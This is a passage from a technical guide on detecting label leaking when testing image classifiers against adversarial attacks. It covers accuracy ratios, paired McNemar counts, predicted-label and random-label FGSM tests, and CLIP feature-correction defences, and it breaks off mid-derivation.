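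Training mode also updates the stored batch-normalization statistics, so the model changes slightly as the tester works through the populations. To check whether the model was left in training mode, the tester can classify a few images alone and then again in different batches. In evaluation mode, each image's probabilities should agree except for rounding. The attack's gradients should also be computed in evaluation mode.

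Kurakin and colleagues recommend mixing clean and adversarial images in each training batch. The mix in a test batch doesn't affect the results if batch normalization uses fixed statistics.

### When the picture itself changes class

All these comparisons assume that an image of a cat still looks like a cat after the attack. With a large enough epsilon it may not, and the original label is then the wrong standard. Scoring against that label penalizes a model that classifies the new image correctly and rewards one that infers the old label from the perturbation.

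Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this begins before the picture has plainly changed. Suppose the correct description of a blurry photograph is an 80% chance of cat and a 20% chance of dog. An attack can shift those chances while the dataset still records "cat". For an idealised attack, they prove that the shift, measured as the distance between the two sets of probabilities, is at least

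(ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M

Here q is the probability of the recorded label on the clean image, and L limits how fast that probability can change. σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of the probability within the budget. The first term grows with epsilon and is larger for images that were already ambiguous. At large budgets the second term outweighs it and the formula gives no guarantee, so a tester can't use it to find the epsilon at which cats stop looking like cats. In the proof, epsilon is also the length of the whole step, not a limit per pixel.

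Their experiments are more useful as a warning. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with an epsilon of 16/255, kept the original labels and trained a new network on them. It overfitted markedly, as networks do when some labels are wrong. Networks trained on the clean images, or on images with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255, did not. This is indirect evidence of wrong labels, since overfitting is a symptom of them and doesn't show how many there are.

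A more direct check is to show people a sample of images at the largest epsilon, without the originals, and ask them to name the class. If their answers often differ from the dataset's labels, the tester should use a smaller epsilon. Running the test at several epsilons, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, also shows whether a result depends on the largest one.

### Counting images in pairs

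With matched populations, the tester can follow each image from one to the other. Suppose a model classifies 80% of 10,000 clean images correctly, and 81% after an attack. These invented counts would give that result:

| | Right when attacked | Wrong when attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 7,700 | 300 | 8,000 |
| Wrong when clean | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,100 | 1,900 | 10,000 |

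Only 700 images changed. If the attack were equally likely to move an image either way, about half of the 700 would go from wrong to right. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from that even split. Writing b for the number that go from wrong to right and c for the number that go from right to wrong,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (400 − 300) / √700 ≈ 3.8

If the true split were even, a z at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur about once in 6,000 tests. If b + c is below about 25, the approximation is poor and the tester should use exact binomial probabilities. With counts of 8 and 2, for example, the exact probability is 0.11, while the approximation gives 0.06.

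Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images gives a z of about 1.8, which most testers would dismiss as chance. Kurakin and colleagues computed a separate 95% interval for each accuracy, which with their 50,000 images was about ±0.4 percentage points. Those intervals are precise enough to detect a ten-point gain, but a paired test can detect much smaller gains.

The net change alone doesn't show how many images improved and how many got worse. A gain of 100 images could come from 100 improving and none getting worse, for a z of 10, or from 2,400 improving and 2,300 getting worse, for a z of about 1.5. If 500 leaked labels offset 500 successful attacks, accuracy wouldn't change. The leak in the MNIST classifier went unnoticed for a similar reason.

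The same table works for any two populations. When it compares the true-label attack with the predicted-label attack, the leak count is the cell for images classified correctly under the first and misclassified under the second. The opposite cell, for images misclassified under the first and classified correctly under the second, is a useful guide to how many differences chance alone might produce.

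The test assumes that the images are independent, so near-duplicates in the test set would make z too large. Seven populations form 21 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about one pair would look significant even if no attack had any effect, so the tester should choose the important pairs beforehand.

A large z applies only to the network tested. Retraining with a different random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the images, and the new network may behave differently. Suppose five networks trained in the same way gain 1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and −0.6 points under attack. The average gain is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.3, so the training method has no clear effect, even if the first network has a z of 3.8. Pooling the five tables into one would wrongly count each image as five separate images. Using several seeds is especially important for single-step training, where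 one run may collapse and another may not.

### Record sheet

CleverHans asks people who report benchmarks to use a numbered release of the library. Another tester would need the following details as well:

- The model file, its architecture, the training seed, and the attack, label and epsilon used in training.
- The dataset and its version, the image numbers, and any resizing, cropping or rescaling.
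- The library and framework versions, the hardware, and whether repeatable calculations were switched on.
- The model's mode during both attack and classification, and the batch size.
- For each attack, the source of the encoded label and whether the step goes towards or away from that class.
- The number of steps, the step size and the saved starting points.
- Epsilon with its pixel scale, the clipping limits, and the average pixel change after clipping.
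- The noise distribution and the random seeds for noise and labels.
- For every image, the true label, the encoded label in each attack, and the model's answer in each population.
- All four paired counts for each comparison, separately for each training seed, and which comparisons the tester chose in advance.
- The number of images that people relabelled at the largest epsilon, and how often they disagreed with the dataset.

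## Comparing accuracy on clean and attacked images

The simplest test uses only two of the seven populations, the clean images and the true-label attack. The tester calculates the accuracy ratio, which is accuracy on the attacked images divided by accuracy on the clean ones, at several values of epsilon. A ratio above 1 is a warning sign of leakage, as is accuracy on the attacked images that rises with epsilon. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes label leaking as higher accuracy under larger perturbations than under smaller ones.

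Kurakin and colleagues compared networks of different sizes by dividing each network's accuracy on attacked images by its accuracy on clean images. Larger networks also did better on clean images, so accuracy under attack would not have been a fair comparison by itself. They noted that a successful attack should never produce a ratio above 1, because that would mean the attack had raised the model's accuracy.

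FGSM makes the test quick. The gradient at the clean image doesn't depend on epsilon, so without a random start the tester can compute one gradient per image and scale its signs by each epsilon. If the developer trained with a single fixed epsilon, the tester should include that value.

### Why the ratio should not exceed 1

An attack may leave an image unchanged, so the model also misclassifies under the strongest possible attack every image it misclassifies when clean. Accuracy under that attack therefore can't exceed clean accuracy. It also can't rise as epsilon increases, because every perturbation allowed at epsilon 4 is also allowed at epsilon 8.

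FGSM doesn't use smaller perturbations or leave images unchanged, since it moves almost every pixel by the full epsilon. If accuracy on attacked images rises with epsilon, FGSM failed to find more damaging perturbations allowed at the larger epsilon. If the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy exceeds 1, FGSM was a less effective attack overall than leaving every image unchanged.

The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a version of this test, in which evaluators verify that a larger budget always makes the attack succeed more often and that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the distortion is high. Mądry and colleagues note that, on a 0-to-1 scale, an attack that may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. They point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7 after testing only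 with FGSM. No classifier can be that robust at such a budget, so the attack must have been too weak.

### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3, an image network, for 150,000 steps each. They trained one on FGSM images, which encode the true label, and the other on images from the single-step least-likely-class attack, which don't. They tested each on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the same kind of attack as in its training. Epsilon is on the 0-to-255 scale, and the ratios here are calculated from the published accuracies.

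| | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM in training and test: accuracy | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy ratio | | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Least-likely class in training and test: accuracy | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy ratio | | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at every budget, even though the attack is meant to cause errors. Its accuracy on attacked images reached ten points above the paper's best clean accuracy, 78.7%, which came from a deeper network with ordinary training.

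The FGSM-trained network classified 38,300 of the clean images correctly and 11,700 wrongly. At an epsilon of 8, it classified 44,350 attacked images correctly, a net gain of 6,050. Only images it had misclassified when clean could produce this gain, so at least 6,050 of those 11,700 images, or 52%, must have become correct under attack. If the attack also caused 1,000 new errors, 7,050 images must have become correct. The minimum share is 41% at an epsilon of 2, 47% at 4 and 44% at 16.

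The network misclassified these images before the attack, and the attack used a gradient that pushed them away from their correct class. A few could still be classified correctly by chance, but more than half is difficult to explain unless the network makes some use of the encoded label.

Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable, also rose, from 93.2% on clean images to 96.9% at an epsilon of 8. The true class was outside the top five for 3,400 clean images, and the attack must have brought it into the top five for at least 1,850 of them, or 54%. Most of these were probably too far from correct for a small random change to fix.

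The least-likely-class network is an imperfect control because its training and test attacks both differ from those of the FGSM network. The table therefore can't separate the effect of training on true-label attacks from the effect of testing with them.

### Testing with a different attack from the one used in training

Kurakin and colleagues also tested a network trained only on least-likely-class images against several other single-step attacks. Under some of these attacks, accuracy increased with epsilon over part of the curve (their Figure 3). They attribute this to label leaking, even though the training attack never used the true label.

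Their appendix gives figures for one such combination after 90,000 training steps. The network classified 76.3% of clean images correctly. Under FGSM, it scored 72.9% at an epsilon of 2, 75.1% at 4, 76.2% at 8 and 72.2% at 16. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points between epsilons of 2 and 8, almost to the clean level. In the 150,000-step experiment, the network trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack gained only 0.6 points over the same range. The longer training may account for some of the difference.

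A CIFAR-10 experiment in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* shows a larger effect. It used a 110-layer network that also trained on single-step least-likely-class images. The network's clean accuracy was 92.3%.

| Test attack | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Least-likely class (used in training) | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| FGSM with the true label | 86.0% | 95.2% |

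Three of these four scores give a ratio below 1. A tester who reused the training attack would have seen 0.98 at the largest budget and perhaps concluded that the network was very robust. A tester who tried FGSM only at an epsilon of 2 would have seen 0.93. The problem appears only with FGSM at an epsilon of 16, where the ratio is 1.03 and the network correctly classified the attacked versions of at least 38% of the images it had misclassified when clean.

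A test attack that doesn't use the true label can't reveal whether a network has learned to detect that label from the perturbation. The tester should therefore include a true-label attack, even if the developer trained the model without one.

It is less clear why a network would respond to a label that its training attack never encoded. The CIFAR-10 paper argues that the loss behaves similarly at the points the two attacks reach, so training against one changes the network's response to the other. To check this, the paper compared the loss gradients at each clean image and its attacked version. For networks trained this way, the correlation between the two gradients became slightly negative at epsilon values between about 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, a longer step in the original direction tends to lower the loss, and accuracy can recover.

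That explains a rising curve without requiring the network to recognise labels. It doesn't fully explain a ratio above 1, which requires the network to correctly classify some attacked images that it misclassified when they were clean. On those images, the network's own answer differs from the true label, which FGSM supplied during the test. The network may benefit from the label through the negative correlation, as the toy model did through its reversed slope, but an average over 128 images can't show whether this happened on the misclassified ones.

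### Accuracy can rise with epsilon without a leak

Networks with no adversarial training sometimes also become more accurate as epsilon increases. Kurakin and colleagues tested an Inception v3 with the least-likely-class attack and found 27.2% accuracy at an epsilon of 8 and 29.5% at 16. A deeper network went from 30.0% to 31.6%. Neither network had trained on attacked images and the attack didn't encode the true label, so label leakage can't explain these increases. A single-step attack can overshoot, and multi-step attacks can fail too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such failures with a classifier of marks on voting ballots and traced some of them to rounding errors in the gradient.

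A rise in accuracy from clean to attacked images is more informative when it is large and occurs under a true-label attack but not under a label-free one. A rise alone is weak evidence of label leakage, and a rise of about a point on a low score is hardly any evidence.

### Why a ratio below 1 does not rule out leakage

The ratio combines the damage an attack does with any help it gives. Let a be clean accuracy, d the share of initially correct images that the attack turns wrong, and g the share of initially misclassified images that it turns right. Then

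accuracy ratio = 1 − d + g(1 − a)/a

Only the last term can push the ratio above 1, and it shrinks as clean accuracy rises. For the ImageNet network, whose clean accuracy a was 0.766, correcting every error would have added 0.31 to the ratio. For a model with 99% clean accuracy, it would add only 0.01. If the attack also makes that model misclassify 2% of the images it first got right, the ratio is at most 0.99, even if label leakage corrects every original error.

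In the 2014 MNIST classifier, for example, 79 leaked labels at an epsilon of 0.3 (on the 0-to-1 scale) raised accuracy under attack by only 0.8 percentage points. This is small compared with the 17.9% error rate already measured at a slightly smaller epsilon. The ratio was below 1 at all seven epsilon values that Kurakin and colleagues list, from 0.05 to 0.5.

Leakage can also help with images that the model already classifies correctly. If the encoded label keeps the model from misclassifying such an image under attack, d falls and the ratio moves closer to 1 but can't exceed 1. A robust model would produce the same result.

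Malik and colleagues measured how much leakage, as they define it, can occur when the ratio is below 1. They studied a frozen image-text model whose features a defence corrects at test time. Without correction, the model classified 66.5% of clean images correctly across 12 datasets. As they strengthened the correction, accuracy under attack rose steadily and passed 66.5% at a strength of about 1.4 to 1.5. One published defence uses a strength of 1.2, which is below that point, but its reported accuracy was still inflated by 3.7 points at an epsilon of 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255.

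With the strongest correction tested, accuracy was 73.5% at an epsilon of 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, so both warning signs were present. A developer who chose the correction strength by its score on this test would always have picked the strongest setting available, which shows that tuning on a faulty test can select for leakage.

Malik and colleagues call a score above 66.5% impossible for a genuine defence. This assumes that the correction doesn't also improve accuracy on clean images, because 66.5% is the uncorrected model's accuracy. They checked this and found that the correction fixed only a handful of errors on clean images. In general, both accuracies in the ratio should be measured on the same complete system, including any processing before or after the classifier.

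Published results can also indicate what ratio to expect. On CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under FGSM, a ratio of 0.64. A ratio of 0.95 under the same conditions would be worth investigating, even though it is below 1. The comparison has to use the same dataset and budget, though. Their MNIST network had a ratio of 0.97 under FGSM, and it kept 89.3% accuracy under the hardest PGD attack they ran on it.

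### Acting on the result

If the ratio is above 1, the tester should first run the same attack code on a network with no adversarial training. FGSM should greatly reduce that network's accuracy, as it did on ImageNet, where accuracy fell by about half. If accuracy rises instead, the code probably has an error, such as stepping towards the true class rather than away from it.

The excess also has to be larger than chance would produce, which the tester can check with McNemar's test. For example, a network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on random-class attacks scored 76.4% on clean images and 76.5% under FGSM at an epsilon of 8. The ratio is 1.001, and the difference is about 50 images out of 50,000.

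If the ratio passes both checks, accuracy under that attack overstates the model's robustness and shouldn't be reported as a measure of it. This is true whatever the cause, because the model would have made more errors on the unmodified images. Passing both checks isn't enough to show that a label leaked. He and colleagues removed a channel from a ResNet-18 whose ratio had risen from 0.66 before catastrophic overfitting to 1.31 afterwards. After the overfitting, FGSM corrected at least 97% of the network's errors on clean images. This suggests that the network was using leaked label information, but the ratio alone isn't enough to separate that effect from the other changes that came with the overfitting.

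The timing can give a further clue if the developer saved copies of the model during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under FGSM rose suddenly around epoch 13, on both training and test images, just as accuracy under PGD dropped. Computing the ratio for each saved copy would show whether it jumped similarly or rose gradually.

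Whatever the ratio, the next test is to rebuild the attack using the model's own prediction instead of the true label and see whether accuracy changes. This test is urgent if the ratio is above 1, but it is still needed if the ratio is below 1 and falls steadily with epsilon, especially if the model makes few errors on clean images.

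## Changing the label used to build the attack

An accuracy ratio above 1 shows that an attack failed, but not why. To find out whether the encoded label is responsible, the tester keeps the image, epsilon and attack method fixed and changes only the label in the loss. If the model's prediction changes to match the new label, the model must be getting the class from the perturbation, because the image is the same.

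### The predicted-label attack and the leak count

Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the model's predicted class. The leak count is then the number of images that the model classifies correctly only under the true-label attack.

They also suggest using the model's full set of probabilities on the clean image in place of a single label. A single-step attack then has to start from a random point near the clean image, because the gradient depends on the model's probabilities minus the label, and at the clean image itself the two are equal, so the gradient is zero. The tester should save that starting point and reuse it for the true-label attack.

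The predicted and true labels are the same for images that the model classifies correctly when clean, so these images can't add to the leak count, however strongly the model relies on the encoded label. For the FGSM-trained ImageNet network, the count can't exceed 11,700, the number of clean images it misclassified. For a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on 10,000 images, the limit is 100. Kurakin and colleagues don't say which label replaced the true one when they found 79 leaked labels in the MNIST classifier. If it was the predicted label, the classifier had misclassified all 79 digits when they were clean. A leak count is therefore hard to interpret without the number of clean images that the model misclassified.

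This blind spot also affects the accuracy score. A network that always outputs the encoded label, like the toy model, repeats its clean predictions under the predicted-label attack, so it looks perfectly robust. Kurakin and colleagues report that the leaking effect vanishes when the attack doesn't use the true label. However, they define the effect as accuracy above the clean level, which would vanish even if the network still followed the encoded label. Switching to the predicted label removes the most obvious inflation but may leave much of the rest.

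### Pushing away from a wrong answer

The predicted-label attack can also correct a model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.4 for cat and 0.1 for fox. It predicts dog, so the attack pushes against the dog score and favours cat most. A small shift is enough to correct the prediction, even if the model has learned nothing about perturbations. The true-label attack pushes against the cat score instead, so the prediction stays wrong.

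A sound model should do better under the predicted-label attack than under the true-label one, so equal accuracy can hide a leak. Suppose the predicted-label attack corrects 300 errors by pushing images away from wrong answers, and the true-label attack corrects a different 300 through leakage. The two accuracies would match, but the leak count would still be 300, so the tester should look at individual images as well as totals.

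The opposite count, of images the classifier gets wrong under the true-label attack and right under the predicted-label one, overstates how many answers change by chance here, because it includes errors that the predicted-label attack corrects. The tester can get a better estimate by running the true-label attack twice from slightly different starting points and counting the disagreements.

### The cascade-training result

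*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* proposes training a network partly on multi-step attacks computed from another network that has already been adversarially trained. It claims that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training and occurs even without true labels. Its evidence is the CIFAR-10 network that scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at an epsilon of 16 (0-to-255 scale).

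The claim about true labels holds only for the training attack, since the FGSM attack in the test used them. The paper tested six networks of this depth, and none was more accurate under the least-likely-class attack than on clean examples.

The network reached 95.2% accuracy under an attack that pushes away from the right answer, so a push away from wrong answers can't explain the gain. It could have explained a gain under a predicted-label attack, but the paper doesn't include that test. On the 9,230 test images that the network initially classified correctly, a predicted-label attack would be identical to FGSM with the true label, so any difference in accuracy would come from the other 770. If accuracy had dropped to 92.3% or below, the gain must have needed the true label. Accuracy near 95% would have meant that the network was benefiting from a push away from its own mistakes.

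The paper's explanation is based on the correlation between the loss gradients at clean and attacked images. The measurements come from three 20-layer networks: one trained normally, one trained on least-likely-class attacks, and one trained the same way with an added penalty for changes in its internal features under attack.

As epsilon grew, the correlation fell faster along the attack directions than along random ones, and adversarial training made it fall at smaller values of epsilon. For FGSM, the correlation was slightly negative at epsilon values from about 1 to 3 without the penalty and from 1 to 4 with it. In these ranges, a longer step tends to lower the loss. The gradients at the FGSM and least-likely-class images remained highly correlated with each other, as they must be for the paper's explanation to hold.

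This is reasonable evidence that single-step training bends the loss surface, and it agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues found. It explains the 95.2% less well. The correlations come from 20-layer networks and the accuracy from a 110-layer one. The negative range ends at an epsilon of 3 or 4, whereas accuracy was only 86.0% at 2 and passed the clean level somewhere between 2 and 16. The penalty also widened the negative range, yet the 110-layer network trained with it scored 91.6% under FGSM at an epsilon of 16, just below its clean accuracy of 92.3%. If the negative correlation caused the gain, one would expect a wider negative range to increase it.

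"Natural result" is also too strong. Of the six networks, only the one trained purely on its own least-likely-class images, without the penalty, was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. A network that also trained on single-step images computed from other networks scored 72.9% at an epsilon of 16, and one with cascade training scored 66.7%. The paper observes that the extra images reduce the label leaking.

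The gradient account is still compatible with label leakage. If the loss for the encoded label falls as the step lengthens, the network's output is shifting towards whichever label the attacker used, and when that is the true label, the attack reveals the answer. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes something similar in a few training images, which had a lower loss after the single-step attack than before it. These images appeared before catastrophic overfitting began. The output of a network like this should also shift towards a wrong label when the attack encodes one, which a tester can check.

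### Encoding a random label

The random-label attack avoids both problems with the predicted-label attack. It encodes a wrong label even on images the model initially classifies correctly. And although pushing the model away from a wrong class can make its answer right, it shouldn't make the model choose that class. The test has five steps.

1. Draw a wrong class r at random for each image and save it.
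2. Count how often the model already answers r on the clean images. This is the baseline.
3. Compute the gradient of J(x, r) at the clean image, add epsilon times its sign, and clip the result.
4. Classify the attacked images and count how many answers are r, how many are the true class, and how many are neither.
5. Repeat at several epsilons, and on a network with no adversarial training.

The main result is agreement, the share of attacked images for which the model predicts r. In a model without label leakage, agreement should be at or below the baseline, because the attack lowers the score for r. Agreement well above the baseline means the model is inferring r from the perturbation.

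The baseline depends on how the tester draws r. If r is drawn only from the wrong classes, the expected baseline is the clean error rate divided by the number of wrong classes. For ten classes and 80% clean accuracy, that is 20%/9, or 2.2%. If r is drawn from all ten classes, the expected baseline is 10% for any model, because r is chosen independently of the image. A sound model's agreement with r should then fall below 10% under attack. For example, if the model keeps 50% accuracy under the true-label attack, the tenth of images where r is correct contribute about five percentage points, and the rest contribute very little. An agreement of 8% would therefore be reassuring if r is drawn from all ten classes, but suspicious if r is drawn only from the wrong ones.

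High agreement in an ordinary network usually means that the tester stepped towards r by mistake. In that case, the agreement shows only that the attack worked.

The probability of r before and after the attack is also worth saving. It can rise on many images before r becomes the top answer on any of them, so it may reveal a weak effect that agreement misses.

### The self-fitting experiments

He and colleagues ran the random-label test on networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting. They call the behaviour "self-fitting" because the network learns to recognise information that it put into the perturbation through its own gradient. They tested the ResNet-18s they had trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at epsilons of 8/255 and 16/255 (0-to-1 scale), using the weights saved after each of 100 epochs. They drew each image's random label from all ten classes.

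Agreement passed the 10% chance level after the collapse and kept rising. It reached a maximum of about 40% in the network trained at 8/255 and more than 90% in the one trained at 16/255. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, collapsed sooner, at epoch 15 for 8/255 and epoch 4 for 16/255, and its agreement also rose quickly afterwards. The published curves are for training images, but He and colleagues report similar results on test images.

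Images whose random label was correct make up a tenth of the total, so they can contribute at most ten points of this agreement. The other 30 points at 8/255 must come from the 90% of images with wrong labels, so the network followed the wrong label on about a third of those images. At 16/255 the same calculation gives at least 89%, which means that network was relying almost entirely on the perturbation.

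The result at 8/255 is more mixed. A collapsed network trained at that epsilon scored 99.3% under the true-label attack, but a wrong label could override the picture in only about a third of cases. The network seems to combine the encoded label with the picture, so the label determines the prediction mainly when the picture already contains some evidence for that class. There is usually some evidence for the true class, even in images the network gets wrong, but usually not for a random class. The random-label test can therefore underestimate how much a network gains from the true label.

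These results also bear on Pan's account, in which the training attack eventually has no effect. If that were true, the network would give the same answers on attacked images as on clean ones, and agreement would stay at 10%. The networks in He et al. clearly don't fit this account. He et al. add that a collapsed network should do well on clean images if it treats attacked images like clean ones, but at large epsilons collapsed networks often don't.

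It is harder to tell whether Pan's own network leaks labels. After the collapse, its accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, above the 80% clean accuracy of the first collapsed checkpoint. An attack with no effect shouldn't raise accuracy above clean accuracy, but clean accuracy was still rising, so the two figures may not be comparable. A random-label test on the saved weights would help settle the question.

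He and colleagues also looked for where the network picks up the label. They ranked the 64 first-layer channels of the ResNet-18 by how much their outputs varied across attacked training images. After the collapse, a few channels varied far more than before and many hardly varied at all. The most variable was the channel whose removal cut FGSM accuracy to 13.0%. The highly variable channels also had more varied filter weights, which He and colleagues take as a sign that they respond to fine, high-frequency patterns. When they removed the top channel and continued training, the network regained robustness to PGD for some epochs before collapsing again.

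This is good evidence that the channel matters, but the attack's gradient also passes back through the channel on its way to the pixels. Removing the channel can therefore change the pattern that the attack produces as well as the network's response to it. To separate these two effects, a tester could attack the intact network and give the resulting images to the network without the channel. If agreement also drops on the modified network, the channel is needed to recognise the label. He and colleagues examined only the first layer, so later layers may also contribute.

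### Matched and mismatched perturbations

Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, ran a related test on unlearnable datasets, whose owners add perturbations to stop others from training useful models on them. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of four unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10, which tie each class to a perturbation or a process for generating one. They then modified the test images in three ways, using the perturbation for the image's own class, the next class in the list, or a random class.

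| Perturbation in the training data | Own class's | Next class's | Random class's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different blur for each class | 93.2% | 6.4% | 14.9% |
| One altered pixel | 86.3% | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Autoregressive noise, built up from neighbouring pixels | 100% | 0% | 10.4% |
| A coarse grid pattern | 99.99% | 0.3% | 10.4% |

The figures are accuracies against the true label. They are close to the 100%, 0% and 10% that would result if the perturbation alone determined the answer. The network trained on blurred images scored 23.3% on unmodified test images but only 6.4% on images given the next class's blur, so the wrong blur led to more errors than no blur did.

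The random column shows why testing one mismatched class may not be enough. A tenth of its images get their own class's perturbation by chance. For the blurred dataset, 10% of 93.2 plus 90% of 6.4 gives 15.1%, close to the measured 14.9%. For the one-pixel dataset, the same calculation gives 9.4%, but the measured value is 12.4%, so some classes' pixels must mislead the network less than the next class's pixel does. A tester using this design should try several shifts through the class list, or all of them if there are only ten classes.

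None of these networks had adversarial training, but the test doesn't depend on how a network came to link a perturbation with a class. It keeps the picture and changes the class that the perturbation stands for, as a tester does by replacing the true label in FGSM with another one. The perturbations can also be similar in size. The grid pattern changes each pixel by at most about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its average length, the square root of the summed squared changes, is 1.72. An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.74 before clipping. A perturbation of this size can evidently carry enough information to determine the class, if the network has learned to use it.

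The owner of an unlearnable dataset fixes the perturbations in advance, whereas FGSM computes a new one from the network and the image, so the tester has to rerun the attack with each new label. Unlike an unlearnable perturbation, an FGSM perturbation also pushes the network away from the label it encodes, so a sound network should do worse with the matched label than with no perturbation.

The results for an adversarially trained network may also be less extreme. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a weak form of the same problem. They observe that clean accuracy stays close to normal when unlearnable perturbations are weak and collapses only beyond a certain strength. Accuracies of 90% on attacks built with the right label and 50% on attacks built with the next label would still be strong evidence of leakage.

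A tester can bring the design even closer to the original by copying a perturbation from one image to another. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports such transfer after a collapse, which suggests that this can sometimes reveal a leak. A failure to transfer would be little evidence against a leak, because the network may recognise only perturbations computed for the image they are added to.

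### Reading a set of results

The following numbers are invented. Each network classifies 10,000 test images into ten classes, and the attack is FGSM with an epsilon of 8/255. The tester drew r from the nine wrong classes.

| Network | Clean accuracy | True-label attack | Predicted-label attack | Leak count | Opposite count | Agreement with r, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly robust | 80.0% | 50.2% | 55.0% | 10 | 490 | 2.2% → 0.3% |
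| Follows the label | 80.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% | 1,510 | 10 | 2.2% → 70% |
| Attack has no effect | 80.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 10 | 20 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Follows the label, few clean errors | 99.0% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 52 | 2 | 0.1% → 45% |

These results do not suggest leakage in the partly robust network. It is more accurate under the predicted-label attack than under the true-label attack because the predicted-label attack corrected some of its errors. Those corrections account for most of the 490 images in the opposite count. Agreement fell below its baseline, as expected when the attack pushes away from r.

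In the network that follows the label, the attack built from the true label corrected at least 1,500 of the 2,000 initial errors, while the attack built from the predicted label left almost all of them in place. A tester who had run only the predicted-label attack would have seen 80.0% accuracy on both clean and attacked images and might have reported perfect robustness, which the agreement of 70% rules out.

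The network on which the attack has no effect gives the same 80.0% under the predicted-label attack, but its agreement with r is unchanged. Its FGSM score is still worthless as a measure of robustness, since a better attack might succeed easily, but the cause is the attack's direction rather than the encoded label.

The network with few clean errors would pass most checks. Its accuracy ratio is 0.99, and its leak count is only 52 in 10,000. That count could not have exceeded 100, because it includes only images that the network initially misclassified. The random-label attack can also expose leakage on the 9,900 initially correct images, and it shows the network following a wrong label on almost half of the test set.

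If agreement stays near its baseline but other results still look suspicious, the tester can encode a more plausible wrong label. A network that uses the encoded label only to decide between close alternatives may answer "car" for a picture of a truck when that label is encoded, but not "frog". For images the model initially classifies correctly, its second choice is a good label to encode. The model never gives that answer on the clean versions, so the baseline is zero, and the attack should make the answer even less likely. The tester should also run the same attack on an ordinary network, because a single step can overshoot and produce a few such answers without any leakage.

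## Following the images the model got wrong before the attack

Only images that a model misclassifies when clean can raise its accuracy under attack above its clean accuracy, so a tester can look for a leak by following those images alone. The fullest recent evidence of this kind comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rather than from adversarially trained classifiers. It also comes from defences that correct CLIP's internal representation of an image at test time without changing CLIP itself. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 found such systems to be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, but their conclusions differ on whether the gain is real.

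The same counting method applies to an adversarially trained classifier, and the attack uses the true label in the same way, but the label affects the answer differently. An adversarially trained network has to learn to use the label, whereas a correction can use it without training because its designers built it to reverse whatever an attack did. A result on CLIP can therefore show that a perturbation contains a recoverable label, but not that a trained network will recover it.

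### The split and its control

Malik and colleagues divided their test images by whether frozen CLIP classified the clean versions correctly. They then ran the misclassified images through the correction twice, once unattacked and once after a true-label attack, and counted how many were classified correctly each time. The unattacked run is the control, because if the correction repairs many errors by itself, correct answers after the attack are only weak evidence of label leakage.

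For an adversarially trained classifier, random noise of the same size as the attack is a better control than rerunning the unattacked images, because it shows how many errors an undirected change would fix. Rerunning the unattacked images never fixes any errors, since the network has no separate correction step and gives the same wrong answers again.

The attack displaces an image in a direction that depends on the true label. A third run with the predicted-label attack separates the effect of the displacement from the effect of the true label, because the predicted label is always wrong on these images. The tester should report all three counts as shares of the misclassified images, separately for each dataset.

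### How reversing an attack can give away the answer

CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called a feature, and does the same with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". It chooses the class whose text feature points most nearly in the same direction as the image feature. The defences that Malik and colleagues examined make several noisy copies of the image and average their features into an anchor, a. They then move the original feature f towards the anchor:

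f′ = f + α(a − f)

Setting α = 1 gives the anchor itself, and a larger α goes past it. The reasoning is that noise disrupts the perturbation more than the picture, so the anchor should lie partway back to the clean feature.

A one-dimensional version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Let s be the margin by which a two-class model favours the true class on the clean image, so a negative s is an error. A true-label attack lowers the margin by D, and noise undoes a fraction u of that. The corrected margin is

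s′ = s − D + αuD = s + D(αu − 1)

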